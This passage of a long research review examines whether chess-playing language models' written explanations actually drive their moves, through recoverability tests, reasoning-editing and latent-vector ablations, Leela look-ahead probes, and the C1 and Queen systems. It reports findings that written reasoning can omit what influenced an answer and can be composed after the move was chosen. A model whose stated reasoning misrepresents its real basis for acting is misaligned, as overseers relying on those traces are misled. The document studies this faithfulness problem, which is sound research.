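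In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) show more directly that fluent chess language can be false. They split models' explanations of given moves into small claims and checked these with an engine and other chess tools. When GPT-5.4 had no such tools, 22.0% of its claims were wrong. An ordinary AI judge scored the prose as a whole, and its scores barely reflected these errors. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of GPT-5.4's commentaries, and to the same share of those in which at least half the claims were false.

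A recoverability test can also miss false claims in an explanation, as two examples from Parfenova's pilot study on book positions show. In the first, the explanation supports pushing a pawn to c7 and places White's king on c6, but the final answer is c6c7, which moves the king. A decoder that followed the masked explanation would look for a pawn move, so the test could catch the mismatch. In the second, the model gives the correct pawn move, h4, but describes it as the start of a winning plan when the position is a draw. A decoder could easily recover h4 from this text, so the explanation would count as a success for both targets despite the false claim.

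### What the mask takes away

A mask can remove too little or too much. In an audit of 60 explanations, 56.7% still contained clues such as promotion vocabulary after strict masking. The audit found none after maximal masking, but it checked only for the kinds of clue that this mask is designed to delete. An explanation can still narrow the choice of move without naming a piece or a square, as the description of the trapped king did in the h2h3 example.

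The opposite problem, masking too much, is more serious because in chess a clue to the move is often also the reason for it. If a move is good because the pawn promotes in two turns, a mask that deletes every reference to promotion also deletes the argument. Parfenova acknowledges this and treats the result under the maximal mask as a conservative estimate. Llama recovered 7.3% of the chosen moves under either mask, so the choice of mask seems to have mattered little, at least with this decoder.

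Outside chess, researchers can often remove the answer while losing much less of the explanation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes a test in which a program deleted every sentence that declared the answer, roughly 3–11% of the words in the reasoning, before another model read the rest. The remaining text was still useful, and its value was spread throughout rather than concentrated in a final statement. Chess explanations depend much more on notation. Between 29% and 39% of the segments in the model explanations contained coordinates, compared with 12–14% in Parfenova's recordings of people talking through chess positions. People often said "here" or "in front" instead, so masking notation would remove less from their explanations.

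The study also lacks a baseline score for good explanations. The h2h3 example suggests that even a true and relevant reason can fit several moves, so perfect recovery is the wrong standard. One remedy would be to give the same decoders masked expert commentary, which could come from the 125 positions in Hebbar and colleagues' benchmark that have commentary from a textbook and a Lichess study. If masked expert text also raised recovery by only three points, the low score would reflect the test rather than the models' explanations.

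### Weak decoders and small samples

A decoder that can't read the board will miss clues that a chess player would use. When Parfenova had the models choose moves themselves, Llama 3.3 70B gave a legal move in only 6.8% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 4.8%, partly because many of their outputs had no readable move. Hebbar and colleagues found that 44.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims about chess positions were false, compared with 10.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In both studies, Qwen3-32B ran without its reasoning mode.

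Parfenova answers that the same decoders recovered most chosen moves from unmasked text, so they understood the task and the notation. That is true, but copying a move from a sentence takes no chess skill, unlike finding the pawn move that frees a trapped king. The decoders also gave a readable move more often when they could copy one. Llama gave one in 88% of cases with unmasked explanations, 44% with strictly masked ones and 51% with the position alone. Among its readable answers, Llama recovered the chosen move 9.2% of the time from the position alone and 16.9% with a strictly masked explanation, a larger gain than when all answers are counted. But these two figures come from different subsets of the puzzles, so the positions may account for part of the difference.

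Written answers may also understate a model's chess knowledge. When Qwen2.5-32B scored every legal move from the position alone, it ranked the correct move first in 16–18% of the puzzles. The two decoders named the correct move in less than 1%. Qwen2.5-32B and the decoders are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but scoring legal moves avoids unreadable and illegal answers.

A stronger decoder would solve one problem, but it would also find even more of the correct moves without the text. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend using several capable models and including extra cases in which the first model was wrong. Parfenova's puzzles suit this well, since GPT-4.1-mini got more than nine in ten wrong. A strong decoder that ignored the text would rarely name those wrong moves, so if decoders often recovered them, that would be good evidence that the explanation identified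 the move.

With 50 puzzles, one puzzle changes a percentage in the scoring table by two points. In the decoder controls, the three explanations for each puzzle share a position, so they are not independent. Even the gap between the two targets is unstable at this size. It was clear for Llama on 200 puzzles but small in the masked conditions on 50, and it disappeared for Qwen.

All the explanations in the main tests also come from one model, which plays chess poorly by late-2026 standards and had no chess fine-tuning, so they can't show how training affects recoverability. Testing the San Diego models before and after RL would be a natural next step. If the Best Move model's traces stopped corresponding to its moves, recovery should fall during RL for that model but not for the Best Line model.

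### What a recoverable move leaves open about its cause

Recoverability measures what a text communicates to a reader, so it can't rule out that the model chose its move before writing the explanation. It can also miss reasoning that mattered, because a model might rely on written analysis that is too vague for any decoder to identify the move.

Hebbar and colleagues supplied the moves in the prompt, so their experiment shows that models can easily write explanations for moves they did not choose. Without engine access, the models were also poor at recognising bad moves. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many bad moves its commentary identified with how often its criticism was justified.

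The scoring test also doesn't show whether the explanation caused the choice of move. It shows that an explanation changes Qwen2.5-32B's preferences, but GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanation and chose the move. The explanation's effect on the model that reads it may differ from any effect on the model that wrote it.

Parfenova came somewhat closer to examining the model's own decision by shifting a king or pawn in 25 puzzles. Mistral-7B's chosen move changed in 96% of the altered positions, and the new explanations shared little wording with the old ones (average similarity was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both the move and the explanation evidently respond to the board. But each could do so separately, so to learn whether the move depends on the reasoning, researchers have to keep the board fixed and change the reasoning inside the model.

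## Changing the hidden steps to see whether the move depends on them

If a step in a model's reasoning matters to its move, changing the step should sometimes change the move. Suppose that in the example position a model writes "Black's pawns shut in the king, so the rook mates on a8" and is about to play a1a8. A researcher replaces this sentence with "A black bishop guards a8, so White should play h2h3 first" and lets the model finish. If it now plays h2h3, the text influenced the choice. If it still plays a1a8, it may have chosen the move beforehand, or it may have compared the new sentence with the board and rejected it. One edit rarely settles the question, so researchers combine several.

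### Tests on written reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the reasoning, adding worked examples that biased a model towards a particular answer. The examples shifted the model's answers in that direction, but its written reasoning contained other justifications and did not mention the examples. Written reasoning can therefore omit something that influenced the answer.

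In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself. They ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer | The reasoning changed over 60% of answers to algebra problems, but under 10% in three sets of science questions |
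| Added mistake | Put an error in one sentence and let the model continue | Much the same differences between subjects |
| Filler | Replaced the reasoning with rows of dots | No gain in accuracy from the extra text |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the start and let the model continue | Accuracy almost unchanged |

In one multiple-choice algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

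The filler test checks whether a model benefits just from having more tokens to compute with, and the paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Paraphrase results are harder to interpret than they look, however. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), paraphrases changed 16% of answers, twice as many as added mistakes did, partly because the paraphrases altered much more of the text.

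Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A model needs its reasoning less when it can already answer confidently. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggested something similar about their Best Move model.

Current tests are larger. For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven subjects. They placed the argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested only cases where the argument contradicted the model's usual conclusion, and called the reasoning faithful if it passed three checks:

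1. Without the inserted argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
2. With it, they still agree, or the model explains where it departs from the earlier text.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer.

Twelve open-weight models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as when a model dropped the flawed argument without saying what was wrong with it. The third check is debatable because a model fails if it spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, which is what a careful reasoner would do.

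The pass rate was 24% for programming and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal questions. Adding RL after SFT lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one 7-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 51% in another. Chess models trained with outcome-only rewards showed a similar loss of consistency. Accuracy was a poor guide to the pass rate, with a correlation of only 0.09 after Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and subjects.

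### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Before a language model picks each token, it computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers (a vector). Normally it uses this vector to pick the token, which becomes the next input. In latent reasoning, the model skips picking a token and uses the vector itself as the next input. It can do this several times before it writes words again.

Hao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in a system called Coconut. A vector doesn't have to stand for a single word, so it might represent several possible next steps at once. In the example position, it could represent both a1a8 and h2h3, while a written trace has to describe one of them first. Researchers can't read the vector to check it for false claims, but they can still replace it and see whether the move changes.

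Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, did this with a chess model based on Qwen3-14B. The prompt contained a FEN but no list of legal moves. Training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned from 12,002 positions, each with Stockfish's best move and an explanation in five sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement.
2. **Hiding the steps.** Further SFT replaced the sections with hidden vectors, one section at a time, with two vectors for each. The share of legal moves was 46% with one section hidden and 48% with two, but only 19% with three. Kshirsagar stopped there and went back to the version with two hidden sections, or four vectors.
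3. **RL.** The model trained for 150 steps of GRPO, with four outputs per position.

The final model therefore still wrote three of the five sections in words before giving its move.

### A reward with a gate

The reward for each output was

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{for an illegal move, an unreadable output or a false claim of checkmate}\\ +1 & \text{for a correct claim of checkmate}\\ e^{-\text{loss}/120} & \text{for any other legal move}\end{cases}$$

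The loss is how many centipawns worse the move is than Stockfish's best move. If the best move leaves White 150 centipawns ahead and the model's move leaves White 90 ahead, the loss is 60 and the reward is e to the power −0.5, or about 0.61. The best move gets a reward of 1, a loss of 200 gives 0.19, and a loss of 500 gives 0.02. This is a gated reward, because a move's quality counts only if the move is legal.

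Kshirsagar first tried adding points for legality to points for quality when training a model that reasoned entirely in words. The model earned the easy legality points, and its moves became worse than they had been after SFT.

The improvement may not have come from the gate. GRPO compares each output with the average of its group, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing. With 1 added, the gated reward is 0 for an illegal move and 1 plus the quality score for an ordinary legal move, which amounts to adding points for legality to points for quality. If illegal moves earned nothing for quality in the earlier version either, the improvement must have come from the relative weights or from the way quality was scored. The gated reward also still gives legality a lot of weight, since a terrible legal move scores about 1 more than an illegal one, the same as the gap between the best move and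 the terrible one.

### More legal moves, but no better ones

Kshirsagar tested each version on the same 100 positions.

| Version | Legal moves | Engine's best move | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 38% | 9% | 28 |
| Reasoning in words, after RL | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Two sections hidden, before RL | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| Two sections hidden, after RL | 61% | 9% | 0 |

A false checkmate claim here means that the model wrote that the game was already over. The model used stock phrases for these claims. On two unrelated boards, it wrote that a rook "delivers a perpetual check, trapping the Black King with no escape or defense", changing only the rook's square. (A perpetual check is a way to draw, not a checkmate.) None of the 100 positions was checkmate, and a model that never makes the claim gets a perfect score, so the fall to zero doesn't show that the model can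 recognise a mate. In a later test on 1,000 positions, the model made five false claims.

The disappearance of these checkmate claims may explain nearly all of the increase in legal moves. Assuming that outputs claiming checkmate contained no legal move, only 81 of the 100 outputs before RL offered a move, and 48 of those (59%) were legal. After RL, all 100 offered a move and 61% were legal. For the model that reasoned in words, the same calculation gives 53% before RL and 52% after. RL may have taught both models to stop claiming checkmate but very little about how the pieces move.

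Legality of 61% is also low, compared with 87.6% for Liu and colleagues' smaller model without a list of legal moves.

Agreement with the engine's best move did not improve. Kshirsagar connects this with the ceiling that Hwang and colleagues found. On the 42 positions where the model gave a legal move both before and after RL, the median difference in move quality was zero.

### Six conditions for the hidden vectors

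Kshirsagar ran the model under six conditions, before and after RL, to find out whether it used its four hidden vectors. The last column covers only the model after RL, on 1,000 positions.

| Condition | What fills the four places | Legal before RL | Legal after RL | Legal after RL, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| Substitute | One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other boards | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
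| Noise | Random vectors of the same overall size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Removal | Nothing, so the sequence is shorter | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Removal with padding | A filler token that the model normally ignores | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | Vectors made up entirely of zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The baseline after RL is 58% instead of 61% because of small numerical differences between runs.

Like the unrelated explanations in Parfenova's controls, the substitute and the noise keep something in place but remove everything specific to the position. Neither had a measurable effect, even with 1,000 positions. Removing the vectors caused a small but statistically significant loss of two percentage points in the larger test.

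The hidden vectors also hardly varied from board to board. Their average cosine similarity across boards was 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. This average was the same before and after RL, so the vectors were already nearly fixed by the end of SFT.

The collapse under zeros is probably not strong evidence that the vectors matter, because removing the vectors takes away just as much information and does little harm. Zeros, unlike removal, give the model an input that never appears in training, and they mostly stopped it from producing a readable answer. In the larger test, only 19.0% of the outputs under zeros were readable, and 11.3% of all outputs contained a legal move. About 59% of the readable outputs therefore contained a legal move, which is close to the usual rate. Padding did similar damage on a smaller scale, but still more than removing the vectors did.

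Kshirsagar concludes that RL made the model more robust to disruption. When the hidden steps were replaced with zeros, the model's rate of legal moves fell to 2% of baseline before RL and about 16% after. No other condition showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions. Kshirsagar acknowledges that the result depends on how one counts. Zeros changed the model's move from legal to illegal in 47 of the 100 positions before RL and 49 after. The larger test didn't include the model before RL, so it can't show whether RL made the model more robust.

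### Does the gain lie in the weights?

Kshirsagar argues that RL improved the model's weights (its parameters) and not its use of the hidden steps. Any lasting effect of training has to be in the weights, so the substantive claim is that the new weights don't work by producing or reading better hidden vectors. The best evidence for this is the substitute condition. With the same fixed vector in all four places on every board, legality still rose from 48% to 58% during RL, although the vector carried no information about the position. This is unsurprising if the gain came mainly from no longer declaring checkmate, because a model can drop a stock phrase without calculating anything.

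Kshirsagar did not change the sections on captures, threats and improvements, which the model wrote after the hidden vectors and before the move, so the evidence doesn't cover these written steps. The move may depend heavily on them. Adding mistakes to them, as Lanham and colleagues did to written reasoning in other experiments, would test this.

The experiment is also small. A single author trained each version of one base model once and tested it on 100 positions, so each percentage has a standard error of about five points. The model rarely finds the best move, so it may have no useful calculation to store in its hidden vectors, and a stronger model could use them differently.

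Results from other systems are mixed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, ran similar tests on an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems and reached the opposite conclusion, that the hidden step performs important computation specific to the problem. On problems the model had solved with the help of hidden steps, replacing the steps with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them lowered it to 81.0%, and replacing them with random vectors of the same size lowered it to 90.5%.

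The effect of skipping partly supports this, but the effect of zeros faces the same objection as in chess. Random vectors contain no information about the problem, so their mild effect suggests that the content mattered little. The test also starts from problems the model got right, so a disturbance can only lower the score, and the percentages would fit a set of just 21 problems.

*CALR* (2026) describes a model that needs hidden vectors, but not necessarily ones from the problem it is solving. Removing or randomising the vectors cut its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, while substituting vectors from other problems left it at 0.42. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), each model also kept roughly the same accuracy with at least one kind of uninformative replacement. By contrast, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply when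 the earliest vectors are missing.

The effect of removing hidden steps seems to depend heavily on the task. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained small Coconut models on two tasks and then removed the hidden steps. Accuracy barely changed on a task of following links through a network, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. They also warn that a model can have several routes to the same answer, so the hidden steps may have influenced its answers even if it does well without them.

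### Look-ahead without any written step

Removing written or hidden steps doesn't remove all calculation, because a network also computes between its input and its output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the strong engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead during this computation. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, but they studied only the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters and turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single pass, without writing anything.

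In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then mates on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have some internal record of the rook's later move. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square, so the researchers could look for this record on h4:

1. They changed a detail of the position, such as one piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but a weaker network's output hardly did.
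2. They ran Leela on both positions and stored its internal values.
3. They ran it on the original position again, but overwrote the values for one square at one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how far the probability of the right move fell.

Across about 22,500 puzzles, overwriting layer 10 at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's target square and the changed square, overwriting the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

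The researchers also found that a single number, among about 1.5 million that control how information moves between squares, often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's internal values identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

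Jenner and colleagues used difficult puzzles that Leela solved, so their results don't show that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

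Leela is not a language model. Its input gives it the location of every piece, and it learned from the results of a search program, so it had much better conditions for learning to look ahead than the fine-tuned models did. But it proves that a network can calculate a line of play without a written trace. If a fine-tuned model's moves don't depend on its trace, the model could therefore be recalling patterns or calculating internally, and deleting the trace can't show which.

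Correct internal calculation doesn't guarantee a correct move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. They repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles and found that Leela was still looking ahead. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually preferred a quiet move.

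Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly. When they adjusted the internal values at a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. Someone who saw only Leela's original moves would have concluded that it had missed these combinations, although it had computed many of them.

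## Models trained to put an engine's judgement into words: C1 and Queen

Leela's network can work out a combination without producing any text, while most language models write about chess far better than they play it. Two systems from 2026 try to combine these abilities by giving the reader a good move and the reasons for it. C1, from the University of Toronto, learned from explanations that another language model wrote based on Stockfish's analysis. Queen, from Princeton, has Leela's network built into it.

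### C1: explanations written from the answer

To train C1, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, took the answers from an engine and the prose from a large language model:

1. They chose 39,609 puzzles, aiming for 800 from each of the 50 rarest themes. Themes are labels such as "fork" or "back-rank mate", and a random sample would contain few of the unusual ones.
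2. Stockfish, at depth 24, supplied the principal variation.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher, received the position, the solution and the principal variation, along with the themes, the puzzle's rating and the opponent's last move.
4. The teacher wrote four to ten sentences leading to the solution, as if it did not know the answer. Its instructions forbade any hint that it did.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved almost none of the test puzzles before training. It then learned through SFT to produce the explanation and the move without being given the hints. Its prompt, shown on the model page for UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B*, contains only the FEN, a list of the pieces and the legal moves. The moves are in UCI notation, which doesn't mark checkmate with a #.

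For the example position from the first section, the teacher would know in advance that the answer is a1a8 and the theme a back-rank mate. It might write:

> White's rook on a1 has a clear path to a8. Black's own pawns on f7, g7 and h7 shut in the king on g8, and no black piece can block the check or capture the rook. Moving the rook to a8 is therefore checkmate.

Every sentence in this invented example is true, even though the answer was known before the explanation was written. Explanations of harder puzzles are more likely to be poor, because the teacher may be unable to work out why the solution works. With 8,000 training examples, accuracy was 20.1% for a balanced set of puzzles and 16.2% for a set of hard ones. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to poorer explanations of the hard puzzles.

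Training seems to work better when the teacher writes as if it were discovering the answer. Accuracy fell from 20.1% to 16.3% when the teacher could write openly from the known answer. However, none of the comparisons includes a model trained on the same puzzles with only the moves. The San Diego experiments showed that a model can learn a lot of chess from moves alone, so it is unclear how much of C1's skill comes from the prose.

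### RL and the 900-puzzle test

For RL, the Toronto researchers used another 39,585 puzzles and a variant of GRPO, with 32 outputs per position. The reward depended only on the final move, with 1 for Stockfish's move and 0 for any other. They also tried giving half credit for a move with the right start or end square, but the model then scored 39.3%, slightly worse than before RL. Such credit has little to do with the quality of a move. In the example position, a1d1 would earn half a point for starting on the right square.

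The test contains 500 puzzles spread over 20 themes and 400 spread over four levels of difficulty. Only the first move counts.

| Model | Themes | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (teacher) | 38.0% | 65% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 40.8% |
| C1 after SFT | 46.2% | 51% | 30% | 30% | 26% | 40.9% |
| C1 after RL | 53.6% | 65% | 39% | 39% | 22% | 48.1% |

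After SFT, C1 solved 368 puzzles, one more than its teacher. RL raised the total to 433. C1 averaged 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with the teacher's 6,418. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 76.7% of the puzzles.

On the 400 puzzles sorted by difficulty, C1 solved 165 and its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 177, so C1's overall lead comes entirely from the theme puzzles. The table therefore doesn't support Tang and colleagues' description of that lead as consistent across difficulty levels. The student overtaking its teacher is also less surprising than it sounds, because the moves in the training data came from Stockfish, including those for puzzles that Gemini 3 Flash would have failed.

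RL lowered accuracy on Expert puzzles from 26% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning for hard puzzles may not capture the real logic. They may be right, but the drop is only four puzzles out of 100. In another run, RL on hard puzzles alone produced a much smaller gain than RL on a balanced set, perhaps simply because fewer attempts earned a reward.

The paper does not measure explanation quality directly. It uses first-move accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning, although outcome-only RL had made traces worse in other chess models while improving their moves. C1's explanations may have deteriorated less because its training kept a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, which the San Diego researchers had switched off. This remains a guess without a comparison of the explanations before and after RL.

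### How Queen reads the board

Queen joins two existing networks with a bridge of about 470 million parameters. The first, a 240-million-parameter version of Leela's network, represents the position as 64 vectors, one for each square. The second, SmolLM3-3B, is a general-purpose language model with little or no special training in chess. It does not receive the FEN, so all its information about the board comes through the bridge.

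The bridge consists of sixteen blocks placed between the language model's layers. Each block uses cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network draw on another's internal values. It compares the language model's hidden state d with Leela's square vectors e, forms a weighted mixture of the most relevant ones, and adds it to the hidden state:

$$d \leftarrow d + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{CrossAttention}(d, e)$$

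The number α starts at zero, so the bridge adds nothing at first, and its contribution grows gradually during training. Early blocks take input from Leela's early layers, and later blocks from later ones.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the bridge and some new tokens for squares and pieces. The model answered questions about where the pieces stand, which moves are legal, and how both would change after up to eight further moves. A program wrote and checked the answers. On new questions, accuracy was at least 98.9% for the current position. For future positions, it was 99.97% on where pieces would stand and 96.1% on their possible moves. Weak knowledge of the board, which held back the KAIST and KRAFTON models, is therefore not much of a problem for Queen.

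The next step was SFT on examples of the desired output. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 15,000 positions for about $650, and the researchers kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake.

### Seven rounds of search and imitation

The rest of Queen's strength comes from seven rounds in which the model learned from its own analysis of the positions one move ahead. For each starting position, a round works as follows:

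1. The model explains the position and names three promising moves. If all three are poor, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that result. If it makes a serious error in one of them, that position becomes the new starting point.
3. A program compares the evaluations of the three positions and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one explanation of the starting position.
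5. The program discards the result if the new line of play is no better than the old one. Queen then learns to write the remaining explanations directly, without the search.

Step 3 follows a standard rule for two-player games. If V is the value of a position for the player to move, then

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[-V(s_a)\right]$$

where s_a is the position after move a. Suppose the model rates the three resulting positions at −0.5, +0.2 and +0.9 pawns for the opponent. They are worth +0.5, −0.2 and −0.9 to the player choosing the move, so the first move wins.

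Each round produced between 150,000 and 285,000 examples. The model's rating was 1782 after training on the examples from Sol and rose to 2697 after the seventh round.

### The conditions behind the ratings

Queen's rating of 2697 comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. Each game began with one of two fixed openings. With so few games, the standard error is about 80 points if none are drawn, and somewhat less if some are. Queen's rating is therefore indistinguishable from the median grandmaster's, but its lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance. The rating also fell by 105 points in one of the middle rounds, which may be noise from the small number of games.

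Leela's network still plays better on its own than Queen does, so Queen loses some of the network's skill when it turns the network's judgement into a written answer. Bhaskar and colleagues call this a form of "verbalization debt", the loss that comes from expressing an expert system's knowledge in language.

To find out what Leela's network contributes, the researchers replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. This text-based version was rated 514, and the right comparison is with 1782, because it was tested before the seven rounds. 514 also seems to be a floor. C1, which lost every game, has the same rating, and so does a version of Queen that kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board. A player who loses every game has no finite fitted rating, so 514 probably means only that the model never won or drew a game.

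Results on 1,000 tactical puzzles are more informative. With Leela's network, 73.9% of first moves avoided a mistake, compared with 9.7% with the text description. Without the preparatory questions, the figure for Leela's network was only 1.3%, so the language model has to learn to interpret the network's values before it can use them.

The text-based version had an exact description of the board but none of Leela's chess skill, so the comparison can't show whether a written summary of the engine's opinion would have worked as well. Harini, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (2026), using LLAMIA, a similar system based on Qwen3 and another Leela network. One version received the engine's top moves and evaluations as text, and the other received the same text plus 32 vectors derived from the engine's internal values. The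 version with the vectors earned more reward on all six chess tasks, which included imitating human players and writing commentary. The text-only version ended up following the engine's recommendation whatever the task.

### Good moves with doubtful concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues judge an explanation by the strength of the recommended move, the supporting line of play, and the prose. Stockfish checked the lines. The table shows the results on the tactical puzzles. The last column is the second column divided by the first, which is the share of good first moves that came with a sound line.

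| Model | First move avoids a mistake | Whole line avoids mistakes | Sound line after a good first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

Queen finds more good moves than the other two, but after a good first move, the rest of its supporting line is wrong more often. This may be partly because it finds good moves in harder puzzles, where the rest of the line is harder too. Leela's network also processes only the first position, so Queen has to keep track of later ones itself. Whatever the reason, the strength of Queen's moves doesn't seem to depend on calculating the written line correctly.

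For the prose, GPT-5.6 Sol scored the explanations from 1 to 5. It had Stockfish's three best lines for reference.

| Model | Rating | Moves and variations | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | Lost all games | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

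The concept score covers claims about themes and purposes, such as that a move attacks two pieces at once. A 3 means generally correct but with serious false claims, and a 2 means mostly false claims. Queen is by far the strongest player, but it scores between 2 and 3, below Luna, which is almost 900 rating points weaker. The paper's conclusion that Queen's prose is about as coherent as the leading models' holds for moves and variations but not for concepts. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest that false claims pass from one training round to the next when the explanations are merged.

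The published sample of Queen's output includes the false claim that Black's knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", when knights start on b8 and g8. The recommended queen move can still be good despite this error.

The judge is not independent, since it is one of the models being compared and also wrote Queen's first training examples. It gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts but rated Gemini's slightly higher than its own for moves and variations. The paper reports no check of these scores against human experts. It also does not use an engine to count false claims one by one, as Hebbar and colleagues did for other models.

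C1's low scores come from this test as well. Its first move avoided a mistake in 43.2% of the tactical puzzles but only 38.8% of ordinary positions from human games. The ordinary positions should have been easier, because they usually offer several acceptable moves. C1 trained only on puzzles, where there is always something to win, so it may look for winning tactics in positions that have none.

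### Did the written reasons decide the move?

Both systems learned from explanations whose writer already had the answer. C1's teacher had the solution in its prompt. For Queen, the program chose the move by comparing three numbers, and Qwen3.8-27B then wrote the explanation, under instructions to keep the chosen move "even if a child's narrative sounds more favorable", where a child is one of the three resulting positions.

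In an alternative set of starting examples for Queen, the stated reasons are even more clearly separate from how the moves were chosen. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Sol's prose with template sentences about features such as pawn structure and king safety. These features came from an older, hand-written evaluation, but Stockfish's neural network had scored the positions. The reasons might well be true, but the search did not use them to rank the moves. The model that started from these examples still played better in the early rounds. Before the first round, its rating was 2115, compared with 1782 for the model that started from Sol's prose.

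This history doesn't settle how the trained models work. Neither C1 nor Queen is given the answer before it starts to write, so either could have learned to use its own text to find the move. In Queen's case, the order of the text limits how much it can help. The sample explanation describes the general features of the position in its first paragraph, names the best move at the start of the second, and then gives the supporting line and the case against two alternatives. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons given after the move can't have led the model to name it. They could still change the final answer, which comes at the end, but only if the model contradicted its earlier statement.

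The Princeton researchers acknowledge the risk that Queen might read off Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation afterwards. They tested this on their 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. Of those moves, 391 were still among Leela's top five and 147 were not.

A model that always copied Leela's first choice would have agreed in all 1,000 positions, so the result rules out simple copying. It is weaker evidence against inexact copying. Suppose Leela gives five near-equal moves probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A model that reproduced these probabilities and used them to pick a move at random would match Leela's first choice only 30% of the time. Small errors in reading Leela's values could also change the order of near-equal moves, and the researchers deliberately chose positions with such moves.

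The 147 moves outside Leela's top five are harder to explain in this way and suggest that Queen has developed preferences that differ from Leela's. Seven rounds of training towards moves that did well in a search could easily have caused this. But Queen's preferences, like Leela's, may not depend on words. Queen's hidden states could determine the move, using information from the bridge, before Queen writes the explanation. The test compares two choices of move and doesn't use the text, so it can't distinguish this from a choice based on written reasons.

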